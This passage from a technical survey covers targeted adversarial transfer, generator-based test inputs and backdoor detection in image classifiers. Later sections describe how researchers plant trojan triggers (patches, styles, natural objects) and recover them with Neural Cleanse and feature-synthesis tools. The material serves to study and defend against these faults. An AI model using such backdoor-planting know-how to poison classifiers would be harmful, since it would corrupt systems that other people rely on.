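| ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121 | 12.7% | 74.2% | 85.7% | 87.9% |
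| ResNet-152 to VGG-16 | 9.2% | 60.9% | 67.6% | 65.2% |
| ResNet-152 to ViT-B | 2.1% | 11.8% | – | 39.6% |

The logit loss column probably understates how well that method transfers. Zhao and colleagues reached 62.7% with it from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, and a deeper source model from the same family is unlikely to explain a drop to 9.2%. Success on the source is also a poor guide to transfer. With Inception-v3 as the source, the logit loss reached the target on 99.6% of images on that model, compared with 90.1% for Dual-Flow.

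Liu, Peng and colleagues argue that targeted changes work by adding features of the target class, and that they transfer better when those features are more complete and more numerous. When they covered the buttons in a photograph of a trench coat, ResNet-152's label changed to "lab coat". Adding more sea lions to an image raised the probability of "sea lion" from 0.87 to 0.99. These demonstrations show that visible details affect the classifier, but not why a faint change transfers. The transfer rates are better evidence, since TGAF did better on most receivers than two earlier generators that lacked its internal picture. But that picture comes from the diffusion model, so a successful change may reflect what sea lions look like more than what the source had learned.

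Zhao and colleagues similarly inferred that targeted transfer relies on features that people can also recognise. They started their searches from noise and set no limit on how much the image could change. The resulting images partly resembled their targets, and those made on ResNet-50 transferred to DenseNet-121 84.1% of the time. However, a search without a limit can draw the target, which may not be possible within an ordinary limit.

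### From a shared label to shared features

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, argue that if a targeted change transfers, the two networks probably rely on similar information and use it in the same way. To test how much the networks' features overlap, they changed one image until the source's last internal layer responded to it as it did to a second, unrelated image. They then measured the similarity between the receiver's responses to the changed image and to the second image. A similarity of 1 means that the responses point in the same direction.

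They used a standard ResNet-50 and "slightly robust" versions, which were adversarially trained with a very small budget. The table shows the results for a Euclidean training budget of 0.1.

| Receiver | Target label, standard source | Target label, slightly robust source | Similarity, standard source | Similarity, slightly robust source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
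| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Springer and colleagues conclude that standard networks share few features, and that a label can transfer because of a small overlap or a few easily changed features. Similarity scores are hard to compare between receivers. CLIP, for example, scores 0.53 with the standard source although almost no labels transfer to it, perhaps because its responses to any two images are fairly similar. Within each row, however, similarity and label transfer rise together. A transferred label is therefore reasonable evidence that the networks share some features, but not that they share every feature involved in the change.

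Similar architectures explain part of the transfer. When Zhao and colleagues searched on several networks and tested relatives of those networks, cross-entropy and the logit loss both succeeded about 88% of the time after 100 steps. When the tested network had no relative among the sources, the logit loss succeeded far more often than cross-entropy. ViT and CLIP differ more from the source, because both are transformers while the source is a convolutional network, an older design that processes an image in small patches. Transfer from the standard source to these two models almost disappears, so much of its success on other convolutional networks may depend on the shared design.

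Shared training data is harder to rule out, since most of these networks learned from ImageNet. The closest thing to a control is CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. A source trained with a budget of 1 still transferred 26.7% of its target labels to CLIP, but CLIP differs from the source in architecture and training task as well as data. None of these studies runs the cleaner experiment of training one architecture on two separately collected sets of photographs. Splitting one collection in half wouldn't be enough for a tester looking for proxies. If most planes in the collection appear against blue sky, networks trained on either half could learn the same proxy, and a change that adds blue would transfer between them.

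Zhao and colleagues halved the budget from 16 brightness levels to 8 in a test with ten targets, and the rate of targeted transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 fell from 75.9% to 44.5%. With four ResNets as sources, it fell only from 99.4% to 92.6%. Large changes help, but they aren't necessary for targeted transfer between convolutional networks.

A failure to transfer is weaker evidence than a success. Tests made on ResNet-50 with the logit loss produced the target label on VGG-16 24.0% of the time after 20 steps and 62.7% after 300. A tester who stopped at 20 steps could easily have blamed the low rate on a difference between the networks' features, when the search was only unfinished.

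## Targeted tests with realistic generated images

A change that transfers to a second classifier probably contains a feature that both classifiers use, but a person may still see only faint noise. Some testers therefore search for changes to the internal variables of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. These variables are a list of numbers that the generator, a network, turns into a picture, and the space of their possible values is called its latent space. A small step in latent space can turn a clear sky cloudy or move a dog across a lawn, which a person can see and name.

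Pixel tests exclude such changes. Moving a dog across a lawn changes thousands of pixels by far more than the usual limit of 16 brightness levels, although the picture still shows a dog. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) compared generated tests with their 1,000 seeds. Every test differed from its seed by more than both this limit and the usual limit on Euclidean distance.

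But without a small limit on pixel changes, a tester can't assume that the true label stays the same, since a search for images classified as "cat" can make the generator produce an actual cat. Dunn and colleagues limited how much the generator's internal variables could change in total. In their earlier experiments with people, about 80% of the changed images kept the seed's label, so roughly a fifth of the apparent errors may not be errors.

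### Confident targeted tests

Dunn and colleagues used BigGAN, which can generate an image for any ImageNet label. It has 18 layers, and the early ones control features such as an object's shape and position. Their method adds a number to each output of the first six layers. These numbers start at zero, and a gradient search adjusts them until the classifier ranks the target label first by a required margin.

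Software testers say that a test fails when the program gets it wrong, so a failing test is what the search is looking for. A confident targeted test fails if

p(t) − highest probability of any other label > c,

where c is the required lead. This is the target-versus-rest margin, in probabilities instead of logits. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's threshold κ, a lead of c guarantees that the target's probability is above c. At (0, 0.7) in the four-label example, C has a probability of 0.61 and A has 0.27, so the input qualifies with c = 0.3 but not with c = 0.5.

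The untargeted version only requires the top label to lead the correct label by c. If two wrong labels have probabilities of 0.46 and 0.44 and the correct label has 0.1, the input qualifies with c = 0.3. It would not qualify as a confident targeted test for either wrong label, because their probabilities are nearly equal.

Dunn and colleagues planted eight faults to find out whether such tests would reveal them. For each fault, they retrained a network on images they had chosen, and sometimes relabelled, so that an irrelevant feature separated two labels. They then ran 100 targeted tests in each direction and counted how often the irrelevant feature visibly changed as expected from the fault.

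| Labels | Planted feature | First label to second | Second label to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alp, volcano | High or low colour saturation | 94% | 88% |
| Palace, castle | Clear or cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Wolf, husky | Snow or grass | 68% | 36% |
| Orange, lemon | Leaves or no leaves | 69% | 11% |
| Screen, monitor | Switched on or off | 48% | 32% |
| German shepherd, golden retriever | Tongue in or out | 25% | 34% |
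| Screwdriver, ballpoint pen | Direction of slope | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug, cup | Handle on right or left | 15% | 16% |

People would notice the saturation or the sky in fewer than a hundred tests, but they could much more easily miss the handle. Dunn and colleagues suggest that some networks learned a related shortcut instead of the intended feature, and that the generator can't produce every change. For instance, BigGAN rarely generates lemons among leaves, which would explain the 11%.

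Dunn and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that existing methods have a detection rate of 0%. The argument is good for pixel tests, because a change too small to see can't make a sky cloudy. The detection rates for their own method are less certain. They judged the images themselves and give no comparable rate for networks without the fault, so the generator may have produced some of the changes anyway. They also aimed every test at a pair of labels they knew to be faulty, and an untargeted search that started from a palace might have ended at "castle" too.

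The same method found at least 200 failing tests for each of these pairs on EfficientNet-B4, then among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers. This time the changes didn't point to any simple feature. Changes found by searching a generator can be interpretable, but the classifier may still respond to a feature that people have no word for.

Dunn and colleagues also tried the tests on two networks trained to resist pixel changes. On tests made for EfficientNet-B4, these networks gave the right label for 56% and 53% of the pixel tests, but for 27% and 24% of the generator tests. Training against pixel changes therefore seems to fix fewer of the errors revealed by generator tests than of those revealed by pixel tests. The gap was smaller on tests made for an ordinary ResNet-50, with 36% and 32% correct on pixel tests and 25% and 22% on generator tests.

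Lost labels could account for part of this. If only 80% of the generator tests kept their label, the networks could have reached at most about 80% accuracy. Dividing by 0.8 raises the 27% to 34%, still far below 56%, but raises the 25% to 31%, close to 36%. All these tests were targeted, so comparing pixels with generators can't show the effect of having a target.

### How many untargeted failures keep their label

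Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) measured the label problem directly in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. Their untargeted search, which later work calls GIFTbench, maximises the probability margin loss without gradients. In each of up to 250 rounds, it keeps the best from a population of 25 latent vectors, splices pairs of them together and adds random noise.

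The study compared three kinds of generator, including GANs (such as BigGAN), which learn by trying to fool a second network, and diffusion models. In all, 364 people assessed the misclassified images, with two people per image. An image counted as valid only if both thought it belonged to the classifier's domain, such as handwritten digits. Maryam and colleagues then counted the valid images that still matched the seed's label. The table gives the results for the larger of two noise settings.

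| Images | GAN: misclassified | GAN: valid, label kept | Diffusion: misclassified | Diffusion: valid, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96 | 42 | 87 | 12 |
| House numbers | 83 | 15 | 95 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 69 | 5 | 87 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 85 | 23 | 87 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 99 | 44 | 73 | 63 |

At this setting, the diffusion model produced a misclassified image from every usable seed. Only 4% of those images were genuine errors on house numbers, compared with 86% on pizzas, so the rate of changed predictions is almost meaningless here without the human check. The GAN did better on digits and house numbers, while the diffusion model did better on photographs.

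### Mimicry: mixing the seed with its runner-up

Mimicry, a boundary-testing tool from Weißl and colleagues, adds a target class. It needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It generates images with StyleGAN, a GAN whose latent vector has a separate part for each layer. The early layers mostly control shape and perspective, the middle layers control texture and finer structure, and the last layers control colour. A search can therefore give a car some of a truck's shape while keeping the car's colour.

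1. Generate an image of the chosen label, and discard it if the classifier already gets it wrong.
2. Take the runner-up on this image as the target, and draw a latent vector for that label.
3. Blend the two latent vectors, with a separate weight for each layer.
4. Generate the blended image and read the classifier's probabilities.
5. Adjust the weights with an evolutionary search and repeat, using up to 15,000 predictions.

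The search minimises two quantities. One favours sets of weights that differ from those it has already tried. The other measures how far the seed's label y and the target t are from a tie:

|p(y) − p(t)| / (p(y) + p(t)).

At the seed of the four-label example, with B as the target, the objective is 0.407/0.881, or 0.46. It falls to zero when the two labels tie, although the paper's text describes a balance that rises as the labels approach a tie. The denominator is meant to favour images on which the two labels hold most of the probability, but at a tie the value is zero however little they hold. At (1, 0.7), A and B both score 2, so the objective is at its minimum, but C scores 2.8 and the classifier returns C. If the target stayed at B, this input would count as an ideal boundary between A and B under the objective alone.

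Weißl and colleagues also let the target change from B to another label if that label comes closer during the search, which they call a dynamic target. An objective that follows the current runner-up behaves much like an untargeted margin loss. Mimicry is targeted mainly because its second latent vector supplies the features of one chosen label.

The evaluation compared Mimicry with two untargeted tools on one type of network, WideResNet-50-2. Sinvad adds noise to the latent vector of a simpler kind of generator, and DeepJanus moves the control points of a drawn outline, so it can't handle photographs. Each tool produced 10 boundary candidates per label. On ImageNet, the test used only ten labels, all fish or birds. Weißl and colleagues counted an escape when the classifier's final top two labels did not include the seed's label.

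| Escapes | Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| House numbers | 1% | 23% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 30% | – |
| ImageNet | 7% | 59% | – |

Mimicry also came closer to an exact tie in every comparison, though the difference from Sinvad on handwritten digits could be chance. The differences in escape rate are large, but the measure is lenient, because a search from class A towards class B that ended on the border between A and C would not count as an escape. The two methods also differ in both their generators and whether they use a target. Sinvad's generator tends to blur complex images, which could push them away from the seed's label even if Sinvad had a target, so the escape rates don't isolate the benefit of using one.

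Mimicry takes much longer, at about 80 seconds per 15,000 predictions on the smaller images and 413 on ImageNet. Sinvad needs 3 to 8.

### What people saw in Mimicry's images

About 20 people per data set looked at a sample of the images and selected every label they recognised. In the table, "valid" means that they recognised at least one label.

| Share of judgements | Mimicry: seed's label | Mimicry: target label | Mimicry: valid | Best untargeted tool: seed's label |
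|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 46% | 42% | 97% | 69% |
| Clothing | 42% | 28% | 94% | 27% |
| House numbers | 24% | 33% | 87% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47% | 9% | 80% | 26% |
| ImageNet | 19% | 6% | 71% | 24% |

Weißl and colleagues emphasise the high validity. For a tester who wants errors, how often people still saw the seed's label matters more, and an untargeted tool did better on this measure on three of the five data sets. On digits, people saw the target almost as often as the original, and when they saw the target, the blend had turned one digit into another.

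The ImageNet row is more worrying because people recognised some label in 71% of cases but one of the two intended labels in at most 25%. In nearly half of cases, they saw only something else, such as a third kind of fish. An image can therefore sit exactly on the classifier's boundary between two labels while showing people neither.

### Restricting the generator

One way to get more recognisable images is to keep the generator close to what it draws best. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) studied this in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*. Truncation, a standard setting in GANs, moves a latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

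w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Setting ψ = 1 leaves the vector unchanged, while ψ = 0.5 moves it halfway to the average, which usually makes the images more typical and less varied.

Their version of Mimicry tries the highest-scoring wrong labels as targets. For each target, it searches for the smallest blend that changes the prediction, and it accepts a change to any wrong label. People then judged whether 25 of the resulting images per setting were plausible examples of their class. Diversity in the table is the average difference between accepted images, measured by a network trained to compare pictures.

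| Setting | Digits: plausible | Digits: seeds used | Digits: diversity | CIFAR-10: plausible | CIFAR-10: seeds used | CIFAR-10: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 11 of 25 | 504 | 0.194 | 13 of 25 | 275 | 0.424 |
| ψ = 0.8 | 16 | 461 | 0.215 | 16 | 252 | 0.400 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 20 | 455 | 0.152 | 17 | 158 | 0.383 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 17 | 448 | 0.143 | 16 | 118 | 0.338 |
| Adaptive | 15 | 161 | 0.252 | 13 | 255 | 0.421 |

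On digits, moderate truncation nearly doubled the number of plausible images but made them somewhat less varied. On CIFAR-10, it added only four plausible images, which could easily be chance. On Fashion-MNIST, at least 22 of 25 images were plausible at every setting, so there was little to improve.

The adaptive setting starts without truncation and lowers ψ only until a seed becomes usable. It needed about a third as many seeds on digits and kept the most variety, but it brought no similar reduction on CIFAR-10. Merabishvili and colleagues report these results as a "fault rate", the number of plausible images divided by the number of seeds (11/504, or 2.2%, without truncation). This rate measures the tester's effort, and a classifier with a high fault rate isn't necessarily less accurate.

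Truncation can also change which wrong label is the runner-up. Merabishvili and colleagues found that lowering ψ sometimes produced a runner-up that had received little probability before. The target in such a test therefore depends partly on a generator setting, and truncation also excludes images far from the average.

### HyNeA: steering a diffusion model

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weißl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes HyNeA, which tries to change an image without blending it with another. Mimicry and Detect, a related tool that alters finer-grained features, both use StyleGAN, whereas HyNeA uses a diffusion model and needs gradients from the classifier.

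1. Generate an image from random noise and check that the classifier recognises the requested label.
2. Copy parts of the diffusion model into an auxiliary network. The connections between the two start with weights of zero, so at first the copy has no effect.
3. Feed the classifier's prediction into the auxiliary network and generate the image again.
4. Compute the loss on the finished image and trace its gradient back through every step in which the diffusion model turned noise into a picture.
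5. Update only the auxiliary network, leaving the diffusion model as it was, and repeat until the prediction changes.

The loss for one image is

target cross-entropy + Euclidean distance from the original image,

with equal weights. HyNeA trains a new auxiliary network for every test, so it doesn't need a collection of example failures. The distance term counts pixels, which makes HyNeA something of a compromise: it penalises the large visible changes that a generator makes possible.

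Weißl and colleagues tested HyNeA on ten ImageNet labels (goldfish, three sharks, two rays, cock, hen, teddy bear and pizza) and three classifiers, with 10 tests per label. They replaced Mimicry's losses with HyNeA's. GIFTbench could generate images for only two of the labels, teddy bear and pizza.

"Misclassified" here means that the final prediction differs from the prediction for the original image. An escape is a test whose final label was neither the original prediction nor its runner-up, which implies that the runner-up was the target. The share of tests that reached the runner-up is therefore the share misclassified minus the share that escaped.

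| Classifier and method | Prediction changed | Escaped | Reached the runner-up | Seconds per test | Classifier evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50, HyNeA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 94 | 25 |
| WideResNet-50, Mimicry | 82% | 52% | 30% | 109 | 2,498 |
| WideResNet-50, GIFTbench | 100% | 84% | 16% | 206 | 700 |
| EfficientNetV2-M, HyNeA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 98 | 25 |
| EfficientNetV2-M, Mimicry | 95% | 12% | 83% | 110 | 2,485 |
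| EfficientNetV2-M, GIFTbench | 100% | 84% | 16% | 190 | 282 |
| ViT-L-16, HyNeA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 64 | 17 |
| ViT-L-16, Mimicry | 90% | 25% | 65% | 121 | 2,529 |
| ViT-L-16, GIFTbench | 100% | 75% | 25% | 213 | 318 |

HyNeA reached the runner-up label every time. GIFTbench's results with other labels aren't failures, because it never targeted the runner-up, but they show how far an untargeted search can drift. Its objective favors whichever wrong label currently scores highest, and random noise often changes which label that is.

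The HyNeA paper reports a 52% escape rate for Mimicry on WideResNet-50, compared with 7% on ImageNet in Mimicry's own paper. The HyNeA paper presents the two measures as the same, but the printed formulas differ. If the classifier puts an image just across the border from the seed's label into a third label, the image counts as an escape only under the HyNeA paper's formula. The replaced objectives and much smaller search budget could also have raised the rate, so neither figure is a fixed property of Mimicry.

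HyNeA saves less time than its low number of evaluations suggests, because each evaluation requires a gradient through the whole diffusion process. The time also depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the auxiliary network. With very small rates, a test took up to 20 minutes, while large rates made the images visibly worse.

Twenty people judged the ImageNet results, each seeing one image per label and method.

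| Method | Seed's label still present | Realism, from 0 to 1 | Unsure about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 79% | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| Mimicry | 29% | 0.39 | 7.5% |
| GIFTbench | 46% | 0.44 | 7.5% |

So about a fifth of HyNeA's apparent errors may not be errors, even though its misclassification rate is 100%. Its advantage over Mimicry is too large to dismiss, although the sample is small and the judges agreed only moderately. The figure for GIFTbench is much less reliable. It comes from four images, and in their own study Maryam and colleagues found that 53% of the diffusion model's misclassified teddy bears and 86% of its misclassified pizzas kept their label.

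Survey participants were asked whether the object was present and whether the image looked real, but not whether they could tell what had changed. HyNeA uses the classifier's gradients and stays fairly close to the original pixels, so some of its changes may be as hard to interpret as those in a pixel test. High label preservation makes an error more credible, but it doesn't show why the classifier made it.

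Weißl and colleagues also tested 10 facial attributes, such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses", which the classifier marks as present or absent. HyNeA reversed the chosen attribute every time but also changed 11% of the others on average. Mimicry was faster, at 52 seconds compared with 221 for HyNeA, but it succeeded in only 1% of tests because its generator couldn't produce a face with a requested attribute to blend in.

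### A digit halfway between 5 and 6

Suppose a search blends a 5 with a 6 until the classifier gives each label a probability of 0.49. Of 20 people, 10 call the image a 5 and 10 call it a 6. The classifier returns 6 by a very small margin.

The image is on the classifier's boundary, since that depends only on the classifier's scores, but it isn't an error. Weißl and colleagues treat a boundary image as a failure if the classifier gets its label wrong, and this image has no single correct label. A test that compares the new prediction with the seed's label would still record a misclassification, but it would record a pass if the last decimal place of the scores had favored the seed's label.

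A tester can still learn something from the rest of the blend. Suppose everyone sees a 5 until the image is 40% of the way to the 6, people disagree between 40% and 60%, and everyone sees a 6 after that. A classifier that switches at 50% agrees with people about where the boundary is, so the test has found no fault. If it switches at 30%, every image between 30% and 40% is an error, because everyone sees a 5 and the classifier returns 6. The halfway image still isn't an error, because people disagree about it, although the classifier may call it a 6 with high confidence.

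If the classifier labeled the halfway image an 8, that would be an error, since nobody sees an 8 in it. It would also be an escape, so a targeted test that discarded escapes would discard the one clear error.

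## Finding proxies that lead to one label

When Dunn and colleagues planted faults in image classifiers, they aimed every test at a pair of labels they knew to be affected. A tester with an unfamiliar classifier doesn't know whether it relies on a proxy, or which label the proxy leads to. Research on backdoors deals with this problem. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a proxy that someone has deliberately trained into a classifier, so that any input containing a certain pattern, the trigger, receives one particular label. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so the error rate on them doesn't reveal the backdoor. But experimenters who plant a trigger can check whether a test has found it.

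### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) runs a separate targeted search for every label. Each search looks for the smallest single pattern that sends images of all the other labels to the target label. If the target label has a trigger, the pattern doesn't need to be larger than the trigger, whereas an ordinary label should require a much larger pattern.

The search adjusts a pattern Δ, which has a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which has a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel. The changed image is

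x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ.

A pixel keeps its colour where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where the mask is 1. For a target label t, the search minimises

target cross-entropy of the changed images + λ × sum of the mask.

It adjusts the weight λ as it runs so that the classifier assigns the target label to more than 99% of the images. It applies the same mask and pattern to every image, whereas the targeted tests described earlier fit a new change to each seed.

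The method then compares the sizes of the masks across labels. It takes the median size, finds each label's distance from that median, and takes the median of those distances, called the MAD. Each label's score is

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. A label counts as infected if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

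The four-label example can be given a backdoor by adding a third input number, x₃, which is 0 in every ordinary input, and changing D's logit from −1 to −1 + 40x₃. Ordinary inputs keep their labels. Starting from the seeds (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), labelled A, B and C, the shortest shift that sends every seed of another label to A has a length of 1.12. The length is also 1.12 for B, but it is 0.73 for C and only 0.12 for D. The median is 0.923 and the MAD is 0.195, so D's anomaly index is 2.8 and the method flags it. (Euclidean length replaces mask size here.)

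A perfect untargeted search would also find D, because D is now the nearest wrong label to every seed. But in images, a change fitted to one seed can be much fainter than a trigger, so an untargeted search can succeed without assembling the trigger. Requiring one pattern to work on every image may matter as much as choosing a target.

Wang and colleagues tested six infected networks. For the first four in the table, they stamped a white square on 10% to 20% of the training images and gave those images the target label. The last two came from other researchers, who had designed the triggers to excite particular internal neurons. Sizes are sums of the mask's values, so a fully covered pixel counts as 1.

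| Infected network | Labels | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 15 |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 25 | 23 |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171 |
| Trojan Square, faces | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 |
| Trojan Watermark, faces | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 |

All six infected networks had an anomaly index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. The method flagged the infected label every time, but it also flagged 23 uninfected labels in the YouTube network and one in Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues argue that these labels are easier to reach than the rest. Even so, a tester of the YouTube network would still have to work out which of 24 patterns someone had planted.

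Finding the label was easier than finding the trigger. On the first four networks, the recovered pattern appeared in the same corner as the white square. On the two Trojan networks, it appeared elsewhere and looked different from the planted trigger, although it still produced the target label. In one layer of Trojan Square, Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of neurons that responded most to the recovered pattern. That pattern's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A targeted search can therefore find the right label and a pattern that leads to it, yet miss the planted trigger.

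### When the smallest pattern gives nothing away

The method depends on infected labels being rare and their triggers small. On traffic signs, the infected label no longer stood out once its white square trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The method also failed when more than 8 of the 43 signs had separate triggers, because there were too many infected labels for them to be outliers. The searches still recovered the individual triggers, so a person could have found them by inspecting every pattern.

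Wang and colleagues also planted nine triggers for one label, and a single run found only one. Three rounds of finding a trigger and retraining the network to ignore it brought the success rate of all nine below 5%. A trigger that works only on images of one source label is harder to find, because the search looks for a pattern that works on images of all labels. Searching each pair of labels separately detected such a backdoor in a digit classifier, but the number of searches grows with the square of the number of labels.

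Zhu, Ning and colleagues describe a backdoor in which the attacker trains the classifier to mislabel one or a few particular images without using a trigger. This leaves no shared pattern to reconstruct.

These limits matter even more for accidental proxies. A grassy background, for example, can cover most of a photograph, and if many labels have such proxies, none will look unusual.

### Can people recognise the trigger?

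A recovered pattern is most useful to a tester if people can tell what it depicts. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet network and asked people to identify them from the images that various methods produced. Planting the triggers lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

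| Type of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture of a clownfish produces "albatross" | 92–98% |
| Style | Redrawing the image in the style of elephant skin produces "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A real fork in the photograph produces "cicada" | 31–43% |

The natural features are closest to accidental proxies, since Casper and colleagues changed only the labels of photographs that already contained the trigger object. Half of the patch and style triggers worked on only one source label. For example, a green star made the classifier label a wallet as an orangutan.

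They tested nine methods, all starting from the known target label. One was TABOR, a successor to Neural Cleanse with extra penalties on the pattern. Four generated images that strongly activated the target's logit or the internal neurons that raise it. Another designed a patch that produced the target when pasted onto other images, and two more used an image generator to make such patches look like objects. The last, SNAFUE, searched a collection of natural pictures for ones that drew the same response from the network as a generated patch.

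For each method, 100 people saw ten images per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. The best single method scored 49%. TABOR was among the worst, and no method revealed the style triggers. Showing people the images from all nine methods together gave the highest score, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

Even 49% probably overstates what a tester could achieve in practice, because the participants only had to pick the answer from a list and the methods were given the affected label. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly, so accidental faults may be harder to find.

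They also tried 16 methods that highlight the parts of an image responsible for a prediction. The images already contained a patch trigger, but most methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector at locating it. These methods are not untargeted tests, but the result suggests that explaining one prediction may not reveal a proxy even when it is visible in the image.

### The 2024 competition

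*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up in which one team beat the 49% record. The network also contained four secret natural triggers, which worked on only 18% to 40% of images. All five teams identified the spoon that produced "lawn mower", four identified the chair that produced "coho salmon", and three each identified the carrot ("drum") and the potted plant ("punching bag"). Two teams found all four.

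For "punching bag", one team guessed boxing gloves, which are reasonably associated with the label but were not the trigger. Another team found that maximising the target's logit tended to hide triggers behind the label's stronger natural features. This is a problem for the argument that a targeted change exposes proxies, because a search that adds evidence for a label may add features that should count towards it.

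Two teams dealt with this by penalising patterns that resembled the target. One found all four secret triggers and the other found three. The only other team to find all four used TextCAVs, a method that doesn't search for misclassified images. It translates a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's internal layer, measures how fast the target's logit rises in that direction, and compares the result with that of a clean network. TextCAVs still has to examine each label separately, but it can find a proxy without generating test inputs. For accidental proxies, though, a clean network may not exist, since another network trained on the same photographs could have learned the same proxy.

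### Visual counterfactuals and DiG-IN

A visual counterfactual shows how an image would have to change for a classifier to give it a chosen label. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) requires that the classifier return the target label and that the new image look realistic and differ as little as possible from the original. This targeted test does not require the image's true label to stay the same, so a picture of a dog on a beach may become one that actually shows a cat on a beach.

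DiG-IN makes these images with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates pictures from text:

1. Find the starting noise and text settings that reproduce the original image.
2. Replace the original label's name in the caption with the target's name, while keeping the layout of the picture.
3. Adjust the noise and the text settings to raise the classifier's probability for the target and keep the image close to the original.

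The classifier's gradient passes back through the whole diffusion process, so the method works with any image classifier whose gradients are available, without retraining the diffusion model.

The second and third steps have drawbacks for a tester looking for proxies. The new caption describes a real example of the target, so the change may reflect what Stable Diffusion has learned about cats as well as what the classifier uses. Augustin and colleagues also try to preserve the background, which is where many proxies are. Turning a dog into a convincing cat may therefore reveal little about whether the classifier would label a cat's usual surroundings as a cat.

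Another use of DiG-IN is better suited to finding proxies. It searches for an image on which two classifiers, f and g, disagree about a chosen label y, by maximising

p(y) under f − p(y) under g.

Augustin and colleagues searched for images on which an ordinary ImageNet classifier disagreed with one based on CLIP, which chooses the label whose name best matches the image. CLIP labeled generated images of waffles "waffle iron", stone bridges "steel arch bridge", and metal spoons on wooden tables "wooden spoon". The researchers then retrieved real photographs of the same things. On two photographs of waffles, CLIP gave "waffle iron" a probability of 1.00, while the other classifier gave it 0.18 and 0.02. The real photographs are stronger evidence than the generated images because they show that the proxy leads to CLIP errors even in images that weren't generated to produce disagreement. The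 method can't find proxies that both classifiers share, because it searches only for disagreement.

### Harmful spurious features in ImageNet

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues looked for proxies shared by many ImageNet classifiers. They call a feature spurious if it often appears with a label's object and the classifier has learned to treat it as evidence for that label. They call it harmful if it is enough to produce the label when the object is absent. For example, bird feeders are fully visible in 15% of the training images labelled "hummingbird" and partly visible in another 15%. As a result, classifiers label a bird feeder "hummingbird" when there is no bird in the picture.

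They started with an adversarially trained network because searches on such networks produce recognisable content. For each label, they split the logit into a sum of contributions, each from a pattern of internal activity that varied among the label's training images. For each contribution, they searched from a plain grey image for an input that maximised it. This is close to a targeted test, but the grey image has no correct label and the search raises only part of the target's logit.

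For each label, a person looked at the ten generated images that the network gave the highest probability for that label, along with matching training images. The person marked a feature as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the label's object, the training images consistently contained the same thing, and a heat map showed the network responding to it. Checking all 1,000 labels took about 13 hours. After a second person reviewed the results, 322 spurious features remained across 233 labels.

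Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained the feature but not the object. They found graffiti that classifiers labeled "freight car", eucalyptus leaves labeled "koala", and fountains labeled "fireboat" because of the jet of water. Classifiers also labeled some photographs of bees on a bird feeder "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a "bee" label. Three ordinary networks made the same mistakes as the adversarially trained one. This partly addresses the earlier concern that adversarial training changes which proxies a network uses, but the method could still miss a proxy that only ordinary networks use.

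To measure the effect, they collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. The separation score below is the chance that a classifier gives a label a higher probability on a real example than on a photograph that shows only the proxy. A perfect classifier would score 1, and one that couldn't tell the two apart would score 0.5.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Separation score | Score after SpuFix |
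|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

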